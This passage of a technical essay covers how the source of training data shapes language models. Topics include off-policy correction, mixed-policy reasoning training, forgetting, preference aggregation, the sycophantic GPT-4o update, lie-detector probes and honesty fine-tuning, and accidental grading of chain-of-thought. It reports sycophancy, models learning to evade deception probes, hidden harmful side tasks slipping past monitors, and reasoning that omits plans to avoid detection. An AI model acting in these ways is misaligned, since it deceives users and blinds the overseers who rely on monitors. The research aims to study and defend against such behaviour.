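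In a simulation, ten items earn rewards from 1 to 10, and the old system favours the worst ones. Without correction weights, the new policy ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system chose it. It therefore chooses the best item 4.5% of the time, the same as the worst. With the weights, it learns to choose the best item every time.

The effects on real users were smaller. The correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most commonly suggested videos, and users watched 0.53% more videos, but total viewing time didn't change significantly. Viewing time fell by 0.52% when Chen and colleagues raised the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148. Weighting the data also gives no information about how users would react to videos that no recommender showed. Adding data from the 5% of users who received partly random recommendations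 raised viewing time by 0.07%.

Large recommenders still work this way. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also divides by an estimated behaviour policy, and multiplies the ratios over several steps. The approach would be much harder to use for long texts, because a recommendation is one choice, while small errors in the estimated probabilities of a text's tokens can multiply along its length.

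### Learning from another agent's experience

Data that one agent learns well from can be inadequate for another. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of Q-learning agents on Atari games, with the same design but different random starting weights. Both agents trained on the active agent's experience of playing, with identical batches in the same order, but the passive agent generally did far worse. Across 57 games, the two disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of situations on average.

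Q-learning is supposed to work with data from any source, so Ostrovski and colleagues looked for the cause of the passive agent's worse performance. Training it on the active agent's targets narrowed the gap only slightly, which suggested that bootstrapping was not the main cause. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. The main problem was actions that the active agent rarely took. The passive network had little data for estimating their values, and when its estimates were too high, the passive agent chose those actions in its own play. An active agent that makes this mistake soon sees the poor result and corrects the estimate.

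In a stricter test, researchers copied a trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's play. The copy started with the same weights and skill, but its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. When 10–20% of a passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap between it and the agent supplying the rest shrank substantially. An even split removed the gap.

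These experiments predate reinforcement learning on long reasoning, and a language model trained with a policy gradient does not pick actions by their estimated values, so the percentages don't apply to it. A model's own attempts are still worth including, because data from another writer contains few of the mistakes that model makes.

### Mixing in a stronger model's solutions

On a very hard problem, a model's own attempts may all fail, leaving GRPO no training signal. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) address this in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* with LUFFY. For each problem, the model writes seven answers, and the eighth is a stored solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

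LUFFY calculates advantages over the combined group, without dividing by the standard deviation. This makes the model imitate its teacher most on the problems it can't yet solve. If all seven attempts fail, the average reward is 0.125 and the stored solution gets an advantage of +0.875. That advantage falls to +0.375 if four attempts succeed and to zero if all seven do.

Yan and colleagues set the teacher's unknown probability to 1 for every token, which also avoids problems when models split text into tokens differently. The importance ratio then equals the current policy's probability for the token, $\pi$, so the least likely tokens get the smallest weights. In their tests, this version learned quickly at first but soon stopped exploring and finally did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. They therefore replaced the ratio $\pi$ with $\pi/(\pi+0.1)$. The table compares how strongly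 each version pushes up the log-probability of a token in the teacher's solution.

| Current probability of the token | Imitation | Ratio with the teacher's probability set to 1 | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

LUFFY gives more weight to unfamiliar tokens, but a token with a probability of 0.001 still gets only 1% of the gradient it would get from imitation. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) calls this weakness of mixed training *gradient starvation*. In one of its experiments, the teacher's outputs contained an invented medical fact. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never encountered the fact, and the one trained with the mixed method also scored near zero, even though its data included the fact.

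Yan and colleagues reported that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for reinforcement learning alone and 48.2% for imitation followed by reinforcement learning. On a hard set of problems, a Llama model earned almost no reward when trained only on its own attempts, but its reward rose steadily with LUFFY. Several similar methods soon claimed further gains over imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

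Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs had produced much of this advantage. To save memory, training programs split each batch into pieces and add up the gradients. In one widely used library, only the first piece's gradient reached the optimiser. A smaller bug gave every piece equal weight regardless of how many tokens it contained. The optimiser bug affected the imitation runs but not the mixed methods, which used other software. Fixing both bugs raised the average score after imitation from 48.3% to 54.0% on six benchmarks. The table shows the corrected comparison, with Qwen scores averaged over six mathematics tests and Llama scores over five.

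| Training | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| LUFFY, rerun by Limozin and colleagues | 46.3% | 14.4% |
| Best published mixed method | 53.2% | 21.5% |

Imitation followed by only 50 steps of reinforcement learning reached 55.6% on the Qwen model, using about half as much computation as LUFFY. Limozin and colleagues explain that imitation makes the model good enough that many of its own attempts succeed, so reinforcement learning has plenty of rewards to learn from. Mixed training, by contrast, has to teach the basics and refine them at the same time.

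This is strong evidence against the published claims, but its scope is limited. Both approaches use the same DeepSeek-R1 solutions, so the dispute is about when to use them. One mixed method, SRFT, still did better on tests outside mathematics, scoring 62.5% against 59.9%. Limozin and colleagues studied only two models and trained them only on mathematics. They also point out that nobody has tested whether a mixed stage would help after properly conducted imitation.

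Newer methods try to keep most of the text on-policy. *MOER* (2026) has the model complete expert solutions from openings that get shorter as training proceeds. It warns that failed completions can contaminate the training data or cause collapse. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also starts rollouts from off-policy openings. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) uses the expert solution to steer generation towards a correct answer to which the model assigns a reasonably high probability. HuatuoGPT-3 stops using a teacher's output once the model can write something at least as good. These methods may also limit how much a model picks up from its teacher beyond the intended skill.

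### Why a model's own samples preserve old skills

Training a model to imitate another writer's solutions can also damage abilities unrelated to the task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. When the two methods were compared at the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning had left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while imitation had lowered them substantially.

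Shenfeld and colleagues explain that many different policies can solve a task, and that a model learning from its own correct answers ends up at one close to where it started. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 10% and a wrong answer 30%. Keeping only its correct answers gives 86% A and 14% B. Of all policies that are always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model, 0.36 nats. Imitating a teacher who always writes B would also make the model always right, but with a divergence of 2.3 nats. They prove that, under suitable conditions, policy gradient training ends at the nearest fully correct policy the model can represent.

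They then tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. In a small image-recognition task, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models, it explained 71%. The best predictor was the divergence averaged over the original model's outputs. The theorem concerns the divergence in the opposite direction, which explained 93% of the variation in the image task.

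Reinforcement learning also differs from imitation by learning from wrong answers, so the researchers compared four methods on the science questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that used both right and wrong answers from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as imitation. The model therefore kept its old skills because it trained on its own samples, rather than because it learned from wrong answers.

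Training on outside data doesn't have to cause forgetting. In the image task, imitating labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original model caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Imitating the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning worked as well as reinforcement learning. The data also doesn't have to be perfectly fresh. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that samples from the initial model alone were not enough, but new samples for each pass through the prompts could greatly reduce forgetting.

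Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests made the problem look too easy. They trained vision-language models on a series of recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation, geometry and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting here too, and GRPO's usual KL penalty slowed learning of new tasks without preventing the forgetting. They also prove a limit on how much skill the model can lose on an old task, which depends on how much its behaviour changes on that task's prompts. Changes in behaviour on the new task are a good guide to this loss only if the two tasks are similar.

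The two sets of results are compatible because training on a model's own samples can cause less damage than training on samples from another source, yet still cause too much over a long series of unrelated tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues measured drift on the new task because nobody can list everything a large model could do before training on it. Luo and colleagues instead penalised changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks, which reduced forgetting without storing old data.

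### One score for many judges

Pooling judgments raises a different problem, because people can disagree without anyone being wrong. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from response A and nothing from B, while 40% gain 10 from B and nothing from A. The average benefit is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. If everyone picks the response that is better for them, A wins 60% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model then scores A higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, and adding more annotators only makes that estimate more certain.

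Real choices are less consistent, and how inconsistent they are partly shows how much people care. If each person's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula with these benefits, the majority would pick A 73% of the time and the minority would almost never pick it. A would win 44% of comparisons, so B would score higher. But if the majority gained 3 from A instead of 1, A would win 57% and score higher, even though B's average benefit would still be more than twice A's.

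*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the data, such as who made the judgment. The paper shows that fitting one score to pooled comparisons ranks responses by *Borda count*, which measures how often a response beats the alternatives. In effect, the method converts each person's benefit into a rank before averaging, so a very large benefit counts for little more than a moderate one. In the paper's example, low-income students were a minority who cared a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a type of US student aid, and preference learning gave their preferences too little weight.

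Borda count can also depend on which responses the developers included. Suppose 60% of people rank four responses in the order A, B, C, D and 40% rank them B, C, D, A. A beats B in a direct comparison, but if annotators compare all pairs equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 80%, because B always beats C and D. Adding the two worse responses, C and D, reverses the ranking of A and B even though nobody's preferences changed. A reward model can therefore rank the same two responses differently depending on which models supplied the rest of the data.

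### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers also combine different kinds of reward, and the relative weight given to each can matter as much as its quality. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

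The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably favoured agreeable replies. Its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

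For example, suppose a frank reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 2 points lower on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the total score, the frank reply leads by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, so training rewards flattery even though the scores from each source have not changed. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

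Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. The user trial was a poor check on this reward because both measured whether people liked the replies.

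OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. Its explanation is an early assessment and includes no experiment that removed only the new reward, so it is still unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the user ratings.

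## Whether lie detectors and honesty training need the model's own outputs

Developers who want to catch a model lying, or train it to admit mistakes, need examples of lies and mistakes. The model's own outputs may be the better source, because another writer's lies may look different from its own. But outside examples may teach more, because a model may be unable to identify its own mistakes. Recent experiments support using the model's own outputs for lie detectors, with qualifications, and outside examples for honesty training, though the honesty result comes from a single model.

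### Linear probes

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from these numbers. To detect lies, it computes

$$p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations at one token, $\mathbf{w}$ gives each activation a weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns any number into a probability. Developers fit $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to responses labelled truthful or deceptive. The language model itself does not change.

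A probe flags a response when $p$ exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate (the share of lies flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of truthful responses flagged). *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in situations such as concealing insider trading. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversation, but the paper still describes this performance as too weak for a robust defence.

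A probe reads the activations of the model being tested, even when someone else wrote the text. Examples from other writers are therefore useful only if reading someone else's lie affects the activations in much the same way as telling one. There was some early evidence that lies have common features. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that classifies a model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after a suspected lie, without using activations. The detector was trained only on lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell, but it also worked on other models.

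### SOLiD

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies using probes to help label preference data. A cheap labeller may prefer a convincing lie to an honest answer, and having an expert check every response costs too much. In the paper's method, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), experts label a small set of responses, and developers train a probe on them. Of the remaining responses, those the probe flags go to a trusted, expensive labeller, and the rest go to the cheap one. Developers then train a reward model on the resulting preferences in the usual way.

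Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one example, a log records a 10% efficiency gain from new irrigation equipment, though the manufacturer claimed 40%. The truthful answer gives the gain as about 10%, and the deceptive one gives it as almost 50%.

The experiments simulate both labellers with fixed scores of 2 for a lie that the probe misses, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a flagged lie. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the simulated labellers prefer a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie to the truth 12% of the time. Because missed lies score highest, a model can learn to evade the probe instead of becoming honest. Cundy and Gleave found that this could happen with GRPO, and some of the resulting models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the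 time. GRPO produced honest models when the detection rate or the KL penalty was high enough. With DPO, which trained on fixed answers, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI (2026) tested SOLiD on larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. With the probe set to catch 99% of lies in the training data, the share of the trained model's responses that were both deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for one with 405 billion parameters. Better probes were one reason for the fall. Larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this contributed too. They trained the largest model only once.

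The probes did not go stale during training. Hollinsworth and colleagues built new probes on the trained models' activations and found about the same rates of undetected deception as with the original probes, at both model sizes tested (8 billion and 70 billion parameters). But the researchers had kept each model close to its starting point, at a KL divergence of about 0.15, so a probe might not hold up as well through longer training.

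### Matching the probe to the text it checks

To test whether the source of the text matters, Hollinsworth and colleagues had the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive answers to the DolusChat prompts. They then tried every combination of the model's own text and outside text for building the probe and for fine-tuning, including reward model training. The table compares the false-positive rates.

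| Text used to build the probe | Text used for fine-tuning | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Outside | Lowest | Lowest |
| Outside | Own | Highest | Highest |
| Own | Outside | In between | Nearly as high as the highest |
| Own | Own | In between | Close to the lowest, up to a detection rate of 90% |

When a probe built on outside text checked the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high detection rates. But probes built on the model's own text were not better in general. The most accurate combination used outside text both to build the probe and to test it, probably because the outside answers were shorter and cleaner. It mattered that the probe was built on the same kind of text it checked. If labellers compare a model's own answers, its developers should build the probe on the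 model's own answers too.

The mismatch raised labelling costs more clearly than it raised dishonesty. The larger model had about the same rate of undetected deception in all four combinations. The smaller model was more honest after fine-tuning on outside text, whichever text the probe was trained on.

The test also has a weakness, because the researchers instructed the models to tell most of their "own" lies, adding requests such as "Please be deceptive in your response" to the prompts. In the test sets, only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive answers were spontaneous, as were 122 of the larger model's 2,928. The probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The next table shows how often a probe scored a spontaneous lie higher than the truthful answer to the same prompt, where guessing would give 50%.

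| Model | Probe built on own text | Probe built on outside text |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 61% | 54% |
| 70 billion parameters | 72% | 53% |

For instructed lies, the figures were between 90% and 100%. Using the model's own text therefore helped somewhat with spontaneous lies, but not enough to make the probe reliable. Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that the spontaneous lies were subtle. Some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so it is debatable whether they were lies. The instructed lies may also have been too easy to detect. They were shorter on average than the truthful answers, and some included stage directions such as "nervous smile", which a probe could learn to recognise instead of deception.

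### Probes from other datasets

Developers may have no labelled lies for the task they care about. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore built probes on two other datasets and applied them to DolusChat. MASK contains prompts that put pressure on a model to lie, while TrueFalseFacts contains simple statements such as "The largest flower in the world is the daisy." Hollinsworth and colleagues report these false-positive rates at a detection rate of 90%:

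| Data used to build the probe | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

The models trained with these probes were about as honest as those trained with a DolusChat probe, but labelling would cost far more. Suppose a Qwen model writes 1,000 responses, of which 50 are lies. The expert would review 45 of the lies with either probe, plus about 18 truthful responses with the DolusChat probe or at least 408 with a MASK probe.

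A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, gives every flagged response a low score without sending it to an expert, so an honest response flagged by mistake also gets a low score. FAR.AI warns in its summary of the study that high false-positive rates could make this version fail. But in the paper's test, it worked as well as standard SOLiD even with a false-positive rate of roughly 50%. The researchers did not establish why.

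Other work suggests that the problem is narrow training data, whether or not the model wrote it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* found that the activation patterns a probe relies on most seem to reflect surface features of its training text, while other patterns carry over to new settings. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes with excellent scores on clean tests did much worse when the writing style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored nearly perfect detection, even on styles the probe had not seen. Varied outside text might therefore partly substitute for the model's own outputs. But *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) argues that deception takes too many forms for a single universal probe.

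Hollinsworth and colleagues also list limits of their set-up. The conversation always contained enough information to expose the lie, so an ordinary monitor that reads the text could have caught it. Every comparison paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, unlike real preference data. They did not test reasoning models or mixture-of-experts models.

### Self-report fine-tuning

Besides using probes to detect a model's lies, developers can train the model to admit them. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, introduced *self-report fine-tuning*, which trains a model by imitation on short conversations. The user asks a factual question, and the assistant answers correctly or incorrectly. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The dataset had only 770 conversations, based on 385 questions.

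They trained GPT-4.1 this way and tested it on long tasks unrelated to factual mistakes. In its instructions, they gave the model a secret objective, such as getting a user to reveal an email address, and told it not to disclose this. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and almost never confessed when it had none. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false confessions and has a maximum of 1, was 0.98. When questioned further, it revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

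Li and colleagues found that most of this effect disappeared when they trained the model only on the confessions and not on writing the wrong answers. They describe this as a need for "on-policy" mistakes, but they use the term for wrong answers that the model learns to write during training and would not normally have given beforehand.

### The model's own mistakes

In a project for the spring 2026 round of the research programme SPAR, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested whether a model's real mistakes would work better. They had GPT-4.1 answer a set of exam questions ten times each and kept the questions it got right 40–80% of the time. They used these questions to build two training sets, identical except that one used wrong answers GPT-4.1 had given and the other used wrong answers it had never given.

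Honesty carried over to new situations when the model was trained on foreign errors, but largely did not when it was trained on its own. On two tasks with a secret objective, the model trained on foreign errors had a nearly perfect detection score, while the one trained on its own errors scored much lower. The gap was even wider when the researchers asked open-ended questions about the objective.

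In another test, Chaurasia and colleagues inserted a right or wrong answer as if the model had given it, then told the model to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake. They measured how much more often the model confessed after a wrong answer than after a right one. The difference was 48 percentage points for the model trained on foreign errors and 5 for the model trained on its own errors, about the same as without training. Under a milder instruction to defend the answer, both trained models confessed reliably.

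Training on foreign errors also reduced the model's accuracy much more than training on its own errors. On factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, the model trained on foreign errors was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 43% for the original self-report recipe and 11% for the model trained on its own errors. This may happen because foreign answers pull the model further from what it would normally write, as with the forgetting caused by imitating another writer's solutions.

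The post gives two figures for the untrained model on the same questions, "essentially 0%" in its introduction and 9% in its results. If 9% is right, training on the model's own errors did almost no harm. If the rate was close to zero, that training raised it by about 11 points. The large gap between the two trained models is the same either way.

Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the foreign-error version suits auditing but not a model that people will use. An auditor can train a separate copy and question it about the original model's conversations. When Li and colleagues tried this, the F1 score on their main question fell from 0.98 to 0.90. The copy was also more easily misled when the original model's instructions included an innocent cover story.

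The comparison covers only GPT-4.1 and mostly one random seed, so the size of the gap could differ for another model or run. The researchers also could not look inside the model for a cause, because GPT-4.1's weights are not public.

### Two explanations that failed

The most obvious explanation is that the model believes its own mistakes, so training it to call them false teaches it to contradict itself. Li and colleagues found some support for this idea using difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. Training the model to admit that this answer was false did little to make it honest elsewhere. Training it to say the answer was true, as it apparently believed, restored much of the effect.

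Chaurasia and colleagues measured belief by how often the model gave an answer over repeated attempts. They compared mistakes it made about 13% of the time with those it made about 65% of the time, on equally difficult questions. If belief were the problem, the rarer mistakes should have worked better. The two sets gave nearly identical results on the secret-objective tasks, and both did much worse than foreign errors. Strength of belief therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap. There could still be a sharp difference between an answer a model sometimes gives and one it never gives, and this experiment can't separate that difference from the effect of the source.

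They also considered whether the model had learned only to reject its own answers. Both trained models rejected 89% of foreign wrong answers, which a model with that habit should have accepted. The model trained on its own errors also rejected more of its own wrong answers, 47% compared with 27%. It had learned to admit both kinds of factual error, but this did not make it disclose secret objectives.

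Reduced obedience might explain part of the result. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 followed its standing instructions over a user's conflicting request 72% of the time before self-report fine-tuning and 61% after, and that learning to write false answers caused the drop. In the secret-objective tasks, confessing means disobeying an instruction, so a less obedient model looks more honest. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason their method works. Chaurasia and colleagues did not report obedience for their two versions, so foreign errors may have weakened obedience more.

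### Why the results are compatible

Replacing a model's own text with outside text can make a lie detector worse and honesty training better. A detector works best when its training examples resemble the text in which it has to recognise lies. Honesty training, however, has to change the model's behaviour in situations that its examples don't cover, and examples that resemble the model's usual mistakes may teach it only about those mistakes.

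The model's own text also differs between the two studies. In the SOLiD experiments, the models mostly lied on purpose because the researchers had told them to, whereas in the self-report experiments GPT-4.1 mostly made honest mistakes. An answer from another source that GPT-4.1 never gives may be closer to a deliberate lie, because the model is more likely to represent it as false. Neither study tested whether a model's own deliberate lies would be useful for honesty training. The nearest evidence is a variant in which Li and colleagues trained only on the confessions but added an instruction to answer falsely. Adding the instruction partly restored the effect.

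An experiment could separate who wrote a wrong answer from whether the model believes it. Researchers would take one model with public weights and collect four sets of wrong answers to the same questions:

| Writer | Answers the model rejects | Answers the model believes |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Lies it tells on instruction | Its usual mistakes |
| Another model | Lies the first model would not tell | The same usual mistakes, in different words |

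The answers would need to be at least a paragraph long, because a one-word mistake is the same whoever writes it. The researchers would remove the instruction to lie before training, then use each set for self-report fine-tuning. They would test the fine-tuned models on tasks where confessing does not break an instruction, and measure accuracy and obedience separately. They would also train one probe on each of the two sets of deliberate lies and apply both probes to the model's spontaneous answers.

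If detectors need text that matches the model's own outputs and honesty training needs answers the model knows are false, a probe built on the model's own lies should give fewer false positives than one built on outside lies, but both sets of lies should teach honesty about equally well. If the model's own lies taught honesty as poorly as its usual mistakes did, the model's knowledge that an answer is false could not explain why outside errors teach honesty better. Honesty training would then need outside text, even though detectors do not.

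## Whether developers know what feedback a model received

The methods described so far assume that developers know what wrote each training example and what judged it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had been wrong about this for models they had already released. Some graders had been able to read the models' reasoning, which both companies try to keep out of the reward. Neither company found clear evidence of harm, but their tests could not detect every kind of harm. Later models can also inherit the effects by training on earlier models' outputs.

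Such mistakes are easy to make because a large training run combines many *environments*, the programs that set a task, carry out the model's actions and calculate the reward. Each may have its own grader, such as a checker, a reward model or a language model. Developers can't tell from a log of the rewards alone what the grader read.

### Why developers hide reasoning from graders

Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Developers and automated monitors check it for signs of misbehaviour. Reasoning is *monitorable* if a reader can tell from it what the model is doing, including whether an action will cause harm.

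Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it plans to fake a test result, then does so convincingly. A grader that sees only the result gives a reward of 1, while a grader that also sees the reasoning gives 0. Training on the second grader's scores could teach the model to stop faking results, or it could teach the model only to stop mentioning the plan. In the latter case, the reward would return to 1 and monitors would find no sign of the faking in the model's reasoning.

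### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a technical error that gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning rollouts. The affected tasks were operating software through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, reward models also received the reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later reported it for Claude Opus 4.7, in 7.8% of rollouts.

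Anthropic had already reported a different error in Opus 4.6's system card, a report on the model's testing and training. It wrote that the reward had taken reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of rollouts, mostly late in training, and that all of these rollouts involved simulated users who asked for long reports on topics related to misuse. A more widespread error also affected the model, but this figure did not include it.

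Anthropic does not know whether the larger error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. One of its tests checks whether a model hides information in its choice of words. Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on 11,000 of Opus 4.6's mathematics transcripts and another on paraphrases of the same reasoning. The copies scored about the same on a mathematics competition, so the exact wording carried little hidden information. The test gave a similar result for Mythos Preview. But it can't detect whether a model leaves something out of its reasoning, which is the main danger when graders can see that reasoning.

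SHADE-Arena, a more relevant test, gives a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then measures how often the model completes both without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. In rollouts with long reasoning, the rate of undetected success rose from about zero for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Either exposure to graders or greater capability could cause such changes. Separating their effects would require training the same model again without the error.

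Anthropic concluded that its errors did not pose significant safety risks at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more critical. It counts a third incident, in which graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. It argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding the first error in Opus 4.6.

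Redwood suggests that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance that a random 100 include none of them is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error occurred at a rate of 0.01%, so an inspector would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Redwood also suggests a check that works at a larger scale, which is to change only the reasoning in stored rollouts, score them again and see whether the rewards change.

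Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours, and building a fairly reliable check would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It guesses that many groups were building environments and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. One of its researchers doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. Claude sometimes reasons in its final answer, which graders are supposed to see, and training on that text may also affect its private reasoning.

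### OpenAI's scan of past runs

The same criticism praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning out of its rewards. OpenAI then built a system to detect this kind of exposure automatically, scanned its past training runs and found a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that language models that graded rollouts had seen the reasoning in part of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts, though it is unclear whether this is a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or only of one part.

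OpenAI tested for harm in three ways. First, it compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. Second, it measured monitorability during the affected stages of training and found little change. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again saw no effect on monitorability. Third, it ran experiments that graded reasoning on purpose. All but one of them graded the reasoning in more samples than the accidents had affected in any released model, and the amounts of training tested did not change the properties of reasoning that OpenAI measured.

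OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood mostly agrees, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is that a null result can't rule out a small effect. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because of their instructions, so OpenAI's comparison could easily miss a 1% change caused by seeing the reasoning. In a very large run, even that change could affect a lot of training. Redwood supposes that the whole run contained ten trillion tokens. If the grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the change would affect 1.5 billion tokens. The experiments on engine mismatch showed that a small bias can do serious damage if it is always in the same direction.

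A monitorability score could also stay stable despite a narrow change in the model's reasoning. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. That would be about 15 rollouts per million (Redwood's post gives 150 because of a misplaced decimal point). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. A monitor could still catch it planning a harmful act, but developers would lose an early warning. Redwood puts the probability of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

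OpenAI's results are therefore good evidence against a large, general loss of monitorability, but weak evidence about rare admissions. A more direct test would start with a model that occasionally reveals an unwanted goal, expose its reasoning to a grader in a small share of rollouts, and count the admissions before and after. Redwood asked OpenAI for such experiments. It also notes that OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning it used, so outsiders can't check whether the deliberate experiments were large enough.

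### How errors pass to later models

Fixing a grader does not remove its influence from text that a model has already written. Suppose a grader that sees model A's reasoning teaches A to leave certain plans out of it. The developer then fixes the grader, but uses A's transcripts to train model B to reason. B learns to leave out the same plans even though no grader sees its reasoning, and nothing in B's reward logs shows why.

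Anthropic started Opus 4.6's training on reasoning written by earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. It also trained Mythos Preview on earlier models' transcripts, and those models had learned from still earlier ones. The chain goes back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic no longer gave Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 that incentive directly, but it suggests that training on earlier models' text may help explain why Opus 4.6 sometimes doesn't mention its secret task.

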